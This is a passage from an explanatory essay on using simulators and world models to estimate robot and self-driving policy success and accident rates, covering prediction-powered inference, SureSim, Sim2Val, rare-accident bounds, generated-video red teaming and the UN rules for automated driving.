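The alternative is to measure the proxy's error on the new policy. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives a general method for combining a few trustworthy measurements with many machine predictions, without assumptions about the system that makes the predictions. For a robot, the real trials are the measurements and the proxy's results are the predictions.

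Suppose the testers want one policy's success rate over a range of scenes, each a particular arrangement of objects, lighting and so on.

1. They draw N scenes at random from the range, run the policy in the proxy on each, and average the scores f.
2. They draw n more scenes from the same range and run the policy on each one twice, once in the proxy and once on the robot, which gives pairs of scores fᵢ and Yᵢ.
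3. They add the average difference between the paired scores to the average from step 1.

estimate = (1/N) Σ fⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ)

Suppose the policy succeeds in 70% of 5,000 simulated scenes. In 100 other scenes, it succeeds 90 times on the robot and 74 times in the simulator. The average difference is 16 points, so the estimate is 70 + 16 = 86%. This is lower than the 90% from the robot alone because those 100 scenes were slightly easier than usual in simulation (74% success compared with 70%), and the method adjusts for that.

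The estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average if the testers repeated the whole procedure many times. The first term is on average E[f], the proxy's true mean score over the distribution of scenes, and the second is on average E[Y] − E[f]. The proxy's mean cancels, leaving E[Y], the real success rate, however wrong the proxy is. This requires both sets of scenes to come from the same distribution. If the extra simulated scenes are harder than the paired ones, the two E[f] terms differ, and the difference biases the estimate.

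The extra scenes also have to be new. SIMPLER's coke-can rollouts only repeat the real can positions in four arm colours. If we average the results over the four colours and apply the formula, the simulated terms cancel and the estimate is just the real success rate.

### How much the proxy can save

The testers can also multiply the proxy's scores by a weight λ:

estimate = Ȳ + λ(F̄ − f̄)

Here Ȳ is the average real score, f̄ is the proxy's average on the paired scenes, and F̄ is its average on the extra scenes. A weight of 0 ignores the proxy, and a weight of 1 gives the formula above. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), which uses the method to reduce human labelling, notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even when the proxy is biased. Statisticians had long used the same method, called control variates.

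With unlimited simulation, F̄ has no sampling error, so the variance of the estimate is

(1/n) Var(Y − λf) = (1/n) [σ_Y² − 2λc σ_Y σ_f + λ² σ_f²]

where σ_Y and σ_f are the standard deviations of the real and proxy scores over scenes, and c is the correlation between them, scene by scene. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the best weight, λ = c σ_Y / σ_f. Substituting it back gives

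variance = (1 − c²) σ_Y² / n

This is 1 − c² times the variance from the real trials alone. For 100 real trials of a policy that succeeds 90% of the time, the standard error without a proxy is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3.0 percentage points. The last column assumes that the proxy's scores vary as much as the real ones.

| Scene-level correlation c | Standard error, best weight (points) | Equivalent number of real trials | Standard error, weight of 1 (points) |
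|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 100 | 4.2 |
| 0.3 | 2.9 | 110 | 3.5 |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 156 | 2.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 526 | 1.3 |

The savings are small until c is quite high. With a weight of 1, a proxy with c below 0.5 is worse than no proxy, because it adds more noise than it removes.

Bias still matters indirectly, because two lists of 0-or-1 scores with different success rates can't be perfectly correlated. RT-1 (15%) picked up the can in 92% of real trials and 71% of simulated ones. Even if the simulated policy had succeeded only on layouts where the real one did, c could have been at most 0.46, saving at most 21% of the real trials. In Isaac Sim, where the same policy succeeded 44% of the time, the limits are 0.26 and 7%. Averaging several simulated runs per scene can loosen these limits, because the proxy's score can then fall between 0 and 1.

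### Scene-level and policy-level correlation

Papers usually report a different correlation from the c in these formulas. Jeon and colleagues, for instance, computed their r of 0.989 from eight policies' averages over many sessions, so it doesn't show whether a policy that failed in a particular kitchen also failed in the generated version of that kitchen.

A proxy that gave every policy the right success rate but chose at random which scenes to fail would have an r of 1 and a c of 0. Combining it with a few real trials would give no better an estimate than the real trials alone. A developer who mistakenly used an r of 0.989 in place of c in the formula above would expect 100 real trials to be worth more than 4,000.

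The survey *Physical AI* (2026) calls for validation against paired real outcomes "at clearly defined evaluation units". Here the unit is one policy in one scene, and few of the studies discussed so far publish separate results for each policy in each scene.

Mixing easy and hard tasks also raises c. The increase is legitimate here because the proxy does help predict which scenes the policy will fail, though the same increase is misleading when comparing policies. Testers could, however, get much of the same benefit without a simulator by fixing the number of real trials for each task instead of drawing tasks at random.

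### SureSim on a robot arm

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues applied this method to robot arms in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* and called it SureSim. They use a weight of 1 and compute an interval that is valid for any number of trials, as long as every score lies between 0 and 1. Ordinary intervals rely on averages following a bell curve, which may not hold with 60 trials.

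The team collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. The team tested two policies on a Franka Panda arm. One was a diffusion policy (a network that produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random one), trained only to put a tomato on a plate. The other was π0, trained further on seven objects. For the extra simulated trials, the team used more than 2,100 other object models from a public library. The scoring gave partial credit, such as half a point for a successful grasp.

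Both policies act partly at random, so the same scene can end differently on two attempts. To get a usable c, the team used the same random seed for the real and simulated runs, and averaged 20 simulated runs in which the object started within a 2-centimetre square around its real position.

All three tests had 60 paired trials and produced 90% intervals.

| Policy | c | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated | Result |
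|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | more than 25% of real trials saved |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | more than 20% saved |
| π0, three starting positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | no saving |

Based on the variances, savings could have reached 48% and 35% in the first two tests. The actual savings were smaller, probably because an interval that is valid for any number of trials must allow for unlikely extremes. For the diffusion policy, 700 extra simulations narrowed the interval from 0.187 to 0.16.

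The third test left out the starting position where π0 did worst, which raised π0's average score to 0.98. With almost no real failures left, the real results had very little variation for the simulator to predict, and subtracting its scores doubled the variance. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the method on a policy that is nearly ready to deploy.

More simulation can't make up for too few pairs. As N grows, the uncertainty in the simulated average disappears, but the uncertainty in the average difference depends only on the n real trials. For the diffusion policy, the standard error can't fall below √(0.054/60), or 3 percentage points, however many simulations the team runs. With the real trials alone, it is 4 points. In one check, the team reused its object models to generate as many as 50,000 simulated results, and the interval stopped narrowing by 5,000. Badithela and colleagues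 see this as a strength, since an interval that shrank to zero width would mean the testers were treating the simulator as reality.

The weakest part of the study is its assumption that the 120 real objects and the 2,100 library objects come from the same distribution. In the second test, π0 averaged 0.820 in simulation on the paired objects and 0.772 on the library objects, so the correction lowers the estimate from the 0.825 measured on the robot to about 0.78. That adjustment is right if the library objects are typical of what the robot will face, but if they are just harder than the lab objects, it adds an error of about 5 points that the interval doesn't cover. The team acknowledges that a proper test of the assumption would need a large collection of real objects with matching 3D models, which doesn't yet exist.

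### Minimising variance and losing coverage

SureSim's fixed weight of 1 loses some precision because the best weight is usually lower. Testers could instead estimate the best weight from the paired trials, but they can then underestimate the remaining error, because they are choosing the weight that makes those same trials look least noisy.

Badithela and colleagues compared SureSim with control variates on synthetic data with a known mean, using 100 pairs and up to 10,000 extra proxy scores. At confidence levels of 90% or lower, control variates with an estimated weight often gave narrower intervals than SureSim, but those intervals contained the true mean less often than they should have, and the shortfall grew with the number of proxy scores. They point out that low variance alone doesn't make an estimator good, since one that always returns 5 has zero variance.

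The result is a good reason for caution, but its size is surprising because the intervals came from Chebyshev's inequality, which is very conservative. A 90% interval extends 3.2 standard errors either side of the estimate, about twice as far as a normal distribution requires. For such an interval to miss the true value more than 10% of the time, the estimated standard error would have to be about half the true one, or the estimate noticeably biased. With 100 pairs, choosing the weight seems unlikely to cause this on its own, so part of the problem may lie in how the team implemented the rival method.

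Chebyshev's inequality also gives very wide intervals at high confidence. Moving from 95% to 99.99% confidence makes its interval about 22 times wider, compared with about 1.6 times for the kind of bound SureSim uses. The Chebyshev interval would therefore be almost useless in a safety case that required 99.99% confidence.

### Sim2Val and driving data

Matched scenes are easier to get in driving, because software can rebuild a recorded drive and let the policy drive it again. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, used this at NVIDIA with the best-weight version of the estimate. They also worked out the variance when simulation is limited to k extra scenes:

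variance = (1/n) × [1 − c² × k/(k + n)] × σ_Y²

Researchers measured how close a car came to another vehicle on 138 real drives through intersections, then measured the same thing for those drives in a simulator that reconstructs camera images. The scene-level correlation between the real and simulated results was 0.995. Adding 781 simulated scenes reduced the variance of the estimate by 82.9%. Reaching the same precision without the simulator would have required 807 real drives.

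Unlike in SureSim, almost all the remaining uncertainty came from the limited number of simulated scenes. At c = 0.995, unlimited simulation would cut the variance by about 99%. The reduction for the same measure was 69.5% on 75 drives along curved roads.

These correlations are far higher than those in SureSim's tests, for reasons that may not extend to robot arms. The distance to the nearest car depends heavily on where the other cars were, which the simulator copies from the recording. But whether a gripper holds on to a can depends on friction and on differences of a few millimetres in position.

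The plain correction worked much less well for a four-legged robot. The team wanted to estimate the robot's average error in following speed commands, but the correlation between simulated and real errors was only 0.07 over 200 paired trials, so the correction did almost nothing. The team then used 50 of the pairs to train a small network to predict the real error from the simulated error and the command. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.62 with the real errors.

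Matching the improved precision without simulation would reportedly have taken 38% more real tests, but that figure leaves out the 50 pairs spent on training. By the formula, 145 pairs after training would match 200 real trials. Including the training pairs brings the total to 195, so the saving is about five trials. The published variances fell by only 6%, which is consistent with a small saving.

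Luo, Yang and colleagues also assume that every scene is drawn at random from the conditions the car will meet, and they list this as a limitation. Companies tend to collect interesting or dangerous scenes on purpose, which breaks the assumption.

### Follow-ups without matched pairs

Many teams can't build matched pairs. Copying a table-top scene into a simulator, for example, requires the exact position of each block, which may take a motion-tracking system to measure. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) replaces the simulator in the formula with a network that predicts how the policy will do in a given scene. The network's training data can come from almost anywhere, including simulations, older policies and other countries, but it can't include the real results used to correct the network. To use scarce real trials for both training and correction, the method splits them into groups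 and uses each group to correct a network trained on the others.

In a block-stacking test, the network was trained on 5,000 simulated attempts by one policy and then on 100 real attempts by another. Its predictions for 200 photographs of real block arrangements, taken without running the robot, replaced the extra simulations. This consistently reduced the variance of the estimated success rate.

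In driving, using American test results to help evaluate a policy in Germany reduced the variance by 15 to 20%. Using results from five earlier versions of a policy reduced it by 38.4%, though this second test used simulator results in place of real ones. These reductions are modest, but they come from data that most companies already have.

In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026) dispute that estimating the bias is the best use of a simulator. They use many different simulators, none of which has to match reality. After each real trial, they rely more on the simulators that predicted it better, and they use the combined prediction to decide how much weight the next real trial gets in the average.

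Mahboob and colleagues compared their method with their own version of SureSim on a walking robot, with one simulator setting standing in for the real world. With 30 pairs and 20 extra simulations, SureSim estimated the average less accurately than the 30 "real" trials alone. With 3,200 extra simulations, it was more accurate than those trials and roughly matched their method. The first result is unsurprising because an average over 20 simulations is noisier than one over 30 real trials, so even a perfect simulator would do worse if the testers simply added a correction to its average. The comparison mainly shows that SureSim needs a lot of simulation. They say that they didn't tune it extensively and that its main purpose is to produce intervals.

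Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, extend the betting idea to intervals. To test a candidate success rate, say 80%, they imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and, before each real trial, bets that the result will be above or below 80%. If 80% is correct, the bets are fair and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The testers rule out every candidate against which the gambler reaches 20 units, and the remaining candidates form a 95% interval.

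The method uses the simulators only to choose its bets and takes all its evidence from real outcomes. A bad simulator leads to poor bets, which widen the interval but don't make it invalid. Unlike an ordinary interval, it also stays valid if the testers look at it after every trial and stop when it is narrow enough. The method needs no matched pairs, but it assumes that the real trials are independent draws from the conditions of interest.

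Chen and Weng report intervals 51.6% narrower than those of existing methods, and 32% narrower with 30 or fewer real trials. Their baselines include some very conservative bounds, so the gain over the best alternative is probably smaller.

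## What safety decisions require

People use proxy results to make several kinds of decision about a policy, and each kind needs different evidence.

| Decision | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Which candidate to test next on the robot | A ranking with low regret |
| Whether to release a policy that has to meet a fixed standard | A lower bound on its real success rate |
| Whether to replace a policy already in use | A reliable comparison of how often each policy causes harm |
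| Whether severe accidents are rare enough | An upper bound on how often they happen, for each level of severity |

Pearson correlation, Spearman correlation and MMRV mainly help with choosing what to test next.

### Choosing what to test next

Ranking the policies correctly is usually enough for choosing which one to test in the real world, because that test will reveal a wrong choice, provided it is safe to run.

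In SIMPLER's drawer test, the operators stopped RT-1 (Begin) after two of its 54 planned real attempts because they feared it would damage the robot. In simulation, Li and colleagues ran all 216 attempts, and the policy succeeded in 13.9% of them, with 27.8% success at closing drawers and none at opening them. The published simulation results for this test contain only success rates, so they don't show the risk that led the operators to stop.

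The simulator even scores better on the agreement metrics when RT-1 (Begin) is included. It ranks this policy last, as the table of real results does, which lowers the drawer MMRV from 0.066 to 0.055. But the real success rate of 0.000 in that table is weak evidence, because two failures in two attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as high as 78%. Li and colleagues mark the entry with a footnote about the stopped test.

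A physics simulator could have given a warning, because it computes the forces between the arm and the cabinet. Developers could log the highest force in each attempt, flag policies that exceed the hardware's limits, and check whether operators stop the same policies. This check would require researchers to report a stopped test as a separate outcome instead of scoring it as zero.

### Meeting a fixed standard

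Suppose a customer will accept only policies that succeed at least 90% of the time. A developer has a simulator and three policies, whose real success rates could be either of the two sets below.

| | Simulated | Real, case A | Real, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Policy 2 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Policy 3 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Pearson correlation | | 1 | 1 |
| Spearman correlation | | 1 | 1 |
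| MMRV | | 0 | 0 |
| Policies that meet the standard | | 3 | 0 |

All three policies pass in case A and none passes in case B, yet all three metrics are perfect in both cases. Subtracting the same amount from every real score doesn't change the order of the policies or the gaps between them, so it doesn't change the metrics.

Any rule that decides from the simulated scores and these three metrics therefore has the same inputs in both cases, so it must give the same answer, which will be wrong in one of them. Adding regret wouldn't help, because it is zero in both cases. More trials wouldn't help either, because the example already assumes exact scores.

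The developer needs the real scores to calculate the metrics, and can see from them how badly the three tested policies do in case B. But suppose a fourth policy scores 0.97 in simulation and has never run on the robot. If the pattern holds, its real success rate is 0.97 in case A and 0.67 in case B, and someone who has read only the metrics can't tell which case applies. The mean absolute error does separate the cases, at 0 points in case A and 30 in case B.

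A good estimate of the success rate isn't enough for a release decision, because the true rate could be lower. The lower confidence bound on the policy's success rate has to meet the standard. On the coke can task, three policies succeeded in more than 80% of real attempts. These are their lower bounds at 95% confidence, calculated from 75 attempts each.

| Policy | Real success rate | Lower bound |
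|---|---|---|
| RT-1 (15%) | 92.0% | 85% |
| RT-2-X | 90.7% | 83% |
| RT-1 (Converged) | 85.3% | 77% |

With an 80% standard, RT-1 (Converged) hasn't yet shown that it is good enough, although it may well be.

The number of real attempts needed depends on how far the policy's true success rate is above the standard. If the standard is 90% and the true rate is 95%, about 180 real attempts give an 80% chance that the lower bound will exceed 90%. If the true rate is 92%, the number rises to about 1,300. Matched simulations can reduce these numbers, but only when they predict which scenes the policy will fail.

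### Replacing a policy already in use

The best argument for using rankings in a safety decision starts from a policy that people already accept. Suppose a warehouse has run policy A for a year, and its managers know how often it hurts someone or breaks something and accept that rate. If policy B reliably causes less harm than A, B is acceptable too, even if its exact rate is unknown.

This argument is strong because A's record may be much longer than any test. A robot that does 200 tasks a day builds up 73,000 attempts in a year. The proxy only has to compare two policies, which it often does well if B is a newer version of A. The argument still relies on an absolute figure, but that figure comes from A's record.

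Safety decisions require ranking policies by harm, but nearly all published comparisons rank them by task success. These invented policies show how the two rankings can differ.

| | Policy A (in use) | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Completes the task | 85% | 93% |
| Fails harmlessly | 14.9% | 6% |
| Hits a person or breaks something | 0.1% | 1% |

B is clearly better at the task but ten times as harmful. This could easily happen in practice, because a policy that stops whenever someone's arm comes near will fail some attempts that a less cautious policy completes. A proxy that ranks policies perfectly by success would rank B higher. The proxy would have to be validated on harm too before anyone could use it for this decision. The evidence so far isn't encouraging, since world models that rank success fairly well can be poor at predicting how a policy fails.

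B's lead also has to be larger than the proxy's error. The real coke-can rates typically differ from the fitted line by 8.4 points. If the two policies were unrelated and had errors of that size, B would need a simulated lead of about 26 points before a developer could be 95% confident that it was really better. Running more simulations wouldn't reduce the lead needed, because the error comes from how the simulator treats each policy. Related policies would need a smaller lead, because their errors tend to be in the same direction.

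Comparing policies on rare harms is even harder. If policy A causes harm once in 1,000 attempts and policy B once in 2,000, testers would need about 37,000 real attempts with each for an 80% chance of showing that B is safer. A simulator can run that many attempts, but the comparison then depends on how accurately it reproduces harm.

B also has to resemble the policies on which researchers validated the proxy. If it doesn't, the proxy can make large errors, as SIMPLER did on Open-π0. The setting has to stay the same too. A's record in one warehouse, with its particular staff and precautions, doesn't show that A would be safe in a family kitchen.

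Harm can build up when a policy is replaced repeatedly, because a test can usually show only that the new policy is no worse than the old one by more than some margin. If each release may be up to 10% more harmful than the last, ten releases could make the robot 2.6 times as harmful (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6), even though each one passed its test. Developers can prevent this by comparing every new policy with the original policy, A.

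### Ruling out rare accidents

Suppose a policy harms someone with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of seeing no accident in n attempts is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To rule out a given p at 95% confidence, testers need enough accident-free attempts to make this chance 5% or less. Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small,

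n ≈ 3 / p

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Accident rate to rule out | Accident-free attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 attempts without an accident. A single accident raises the requirement to about 4,700. Most robot studies use far fewer attempts. If a policy had picked up the can in all 75 of SIMPLER's real trials, that would have ruled out only failure rates above 3.9%.

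A rate of 0.1% is also too high for serious accidents. At 200 tasks a day, it means an accident every five days. If the owners would accept one severe injury in ten years, the rate has to be below about 1 in 730,000. Showing that takes 2.2 million accident-free attempts, which would take seven years on the automated station built by Zhou and colleagues, at 850 attempts a day.

The attempts also have to be independent draws from the conditions that the robot will meet. Testing a policy 40 times at each of 75 can positions gives 3,000 attempts, but if the policy fails at one particular position, that position might not be among the 75. If the developers change the policy after an accident, the count starts again, at least for failures that the change could have affected.

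A simulator can run 3,000 attempts overnight, but they show only that the policy rarely causes accidents in the simulator. To carry this over to the robot, compare the same scene in both:

real accident rate ≤ simulated accident rate + missed accident rate

The missed accident rate is the share of scenes in which the robot causes an accident and the simulator shows none. To show that this rate is below 0.1%, testers need about 3,000 matched real attempts without a missed accident. But if the robot had no accidents at all in those attempts, they would be enough to show that its real accident rate is below 0.1%, without the simulator. For very rare events, simulation reduces the number of real trials needed only if testers make some further assumption about when accidents happen.

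Such assumptions can be reasonable. Suppose people reach into the robot's workspace in 1% of attempts, and accidents can happen only then. An overall rate below 0.1% then requires a rate below 10% in those attempts, and 29 accident-free trials with a dummy hand would show it. The weak point is the claim that accidents can happen only when a hand is there. Simulating the other 99% of attempts to look for unexpected accidents can help test it.

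A single bound on the failure rate isn't enough when failures range from a scratched table to a broken finger. Testers would have to set a tolerable rate for each level of harm, and the worst harms need the most trials because their tolerable rates are lowest.

### Looking for dangerous behaviour in generated video

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team used red teaming, which means trying to make a system misbehave. The team edited photographs of a real workspace to add hazards, then ran the policy in the Veo world model.

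They left out scenes where the instruction is plainly dangerous, such as pouring bleach on an electronic device, because a separate filter could refuse those without running the policy. They wanted scenes where the danger depends on what the robot does. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, kept a scene only if it was ambiguous and contained a hazard that neither the image nor the instruction alone was enough to resolve. For example, the instruction might be "pick up the bottle" when one of several bottles is unsafe.

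In one generated video, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and the gripper touched a person's hand on its way to the block. In another, the robot closed a laptop while a pair of scissors lay on it, which could break the screen. The real robot did the same things when both scenes were recreated with real props.

This evidence is convincing even if the world model's success rates are wrong, because the team confirmed each accident on the robot. But the paper gives only examples. It doesn't report how often the policy behaved unsafely, how many of the generated accidents failed to happen on the robot, or how many real dangers the world model missed. The examples show that the policy can be dangerous, but a search that found nothing would be much weaker evidence that a policy was safe. To estimate the missed dangers, the team would have to use props to test scenes on the robot where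 the world model showed no problem.

The search will probably miss some hazards. Each generated attempt lasts only eight seconds, so the search can't find an accident that develops over a minute. The world model also has trouble with contact, particularly with small objects, which are many of the hazards on a table, and it sometimes makes an object appear from nowhere.

The generated success rates were lower than the real ones, but that doesn't necessarily make them a cautious estimate of harm. If the gripper drops a knife in the generated video but holds on to it in reality, the video won't show what the robot does with the knife next. The team recommends combining large-scale virtual testing with careful small-scale tests on hardware, and adds that the props don't fully represent the real hazards.

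### Surgery

Testing a surgical policy on tissue is slow and requires ethical approval. In *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*, Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues (2025) trained a world model on recordings from a research version of the da Vinci surgical robot. They tested three kinds of policy, each at half and full training, on four suturing tasks such as picking up a needle and tying a knot. Each policy made ten real attempts per task on a practice pad, and the world model generated three videos from the opening image of each attempt.

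Across all 24 combinations of policy and task, r was 0.718. The next table compares the world model with a version trained without recordings of failed attempts. It also shows the results when an automatic judge replaces the human raters. The correlation and MMRV are averages over the four tasks.

| World model and judge | r | MMRV | Bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on successes and failures, human raters | 0.707 | 0.129 | +14.0 |
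| Trained on successes only, human raters | 0.617 | 0.146 | +32.5 |
| Trained on successes and failures, automatic judge | 0.666 | 0.096 | +15.3 |

Leaving out the failures hardly changed MMRV but more than doubled the bias. A team that checked only the ranking might have kept the version without failures, which overestimated success by about a third of all attempts. Even the better version overestimates success by 14 percentage points on average. In some of its videos, a needle snaps into a gripper that isn't lined up with it. With these scores, the proxy is suited to how Zbinden and colleagues use it, which is to pick the most promising policies for real tests. They still call real testing essential as the final step.

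They also tried one policy on gallbladder surgery, using pig tissue outside the body. The policy succeeded in 7 of 9 real attempts and 8 of 9 generated ones. The totals are close, but two failures in nine real attempts are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 55%.

The scoring also doesn't account for the severity of a failure. In the generated failures, the scissors either missed the duct, which might require a second try, or cut the wrong tube, which could seriously injure a patient. Each counts as one failure. Two raters labeled three generated videos of each attempt, and the attempt counted as a success if more than half of the six labels were successes. An attempt could therefore pass even if one of its videos showed the robot cutting the wrong tube, because the other two videos could supply four success labels. A majority vote is a sensible way to reduce noise when estimating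 a success rate, but a safety test should score each attempt by its worst video.

### Risk profile as a goal

The central measure in Ma and colleagues' GigaWorld-1 study is a correlation between real and generated success rates. This correlation doesn't depend on how harmful the failures are, even though they want a world model to preserve the "risk profile" of real policies.

Their 0-to-3 grade for individual rollouts comes closer to what safety decisions require. A generated rollout gets the top grade only if the robot's movements, the objects and the outcome all match the real attempt, so the grade partly reflects how the policy failed. But a rollout that misses an injury loses no more points than one that misses a dropped sponge. To measure agreement on risk, the team could list the harmful outcomes that matter, count how often each policy causes them in reality and in the world model,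 and publish both sets of rates.

Such a count would need a judge that can recognise harm. Ma and colleagues trained a vision-language model to assign their grades. On more than 5,000 videos, it matched the human grade 87.8% of the time and was within one grade 99.2% of the time. But a one-grade error can still mean misjudging whether the generated outcome was right, since grades 1 and 2 differ on this.

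They also used a general vision-language model to score the physics of contact between robot and object. Its scores had a correlation of −0.11 with the human grades, and they concluded that current models can't yet judge physical realism reliably enough to rank world models. This is a problem for safety tests because many injuries come from contact. If a judge misses a third of the accidents in generated videos, 3,000 videos without a reported accident rule out only accident rates above 0.15%, and that limit applies only to the world model.

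### Rules for self-driving vehicles

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems. Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk, and virtual testing tools must meet what UN News (2026) describes as "strict credibility criteria". Manufacturers therefore need evidence that a simulator is credible before they can use its results as evidence about the vehicle.

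The forum adopted the same rules under two international agreements. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals, but the 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China, doesn't provide for this. An official quoted in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027, while WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a date about a month after the vote. The two dates may refer to different agreements.

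Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the March draft, describes an approach based on safety management and independent audits instead of explicit performance metrics, so the rules don't appear to depend on a particular correlation or error. Manufacturers combine simulation, track tests and road tests, and set out their argument for safety in a document called a safety case, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Draft guidance on the rules covers how to assess a simulator's credibility, and GlobalAutoRegs listed it for revision in time for a September 2026 meeting.

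The EU has had its own version since 2022, in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles. Manufacturers must show what their simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, how well trained its users are, and whether it suits the conditions in which the vehicle will drive. It makes sense to judge a simulator for a stated purpose, because one that is good enough to choose between two braking settings may not be good enough to show that a car is safe. But the regulation sets no fixed thresholds, so much depends on the auditors. An auditor who accepts a high r as proof of accuracy would repeat the mistake in the three-policy example.

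The UN rules also require a system to drive at least as well as a competent human driver. This is a version of the baseline argument, with human drivers in place of policy A. It is harder to apply than a comparison between two versions of one network, because the manufacturer must either test human drivers in the same simulated scenes or compare accident rates directly.

A direct comparison of fatal crashes is not feasible before release. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation used the same reasoning as the rule of three to calculate that a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its fatality rate was no higher than that of American drivers. The UN rules require manufacturers to continue monitoring and reporting how their vehicles perform after release, and require the vehicles to record safety-related data.
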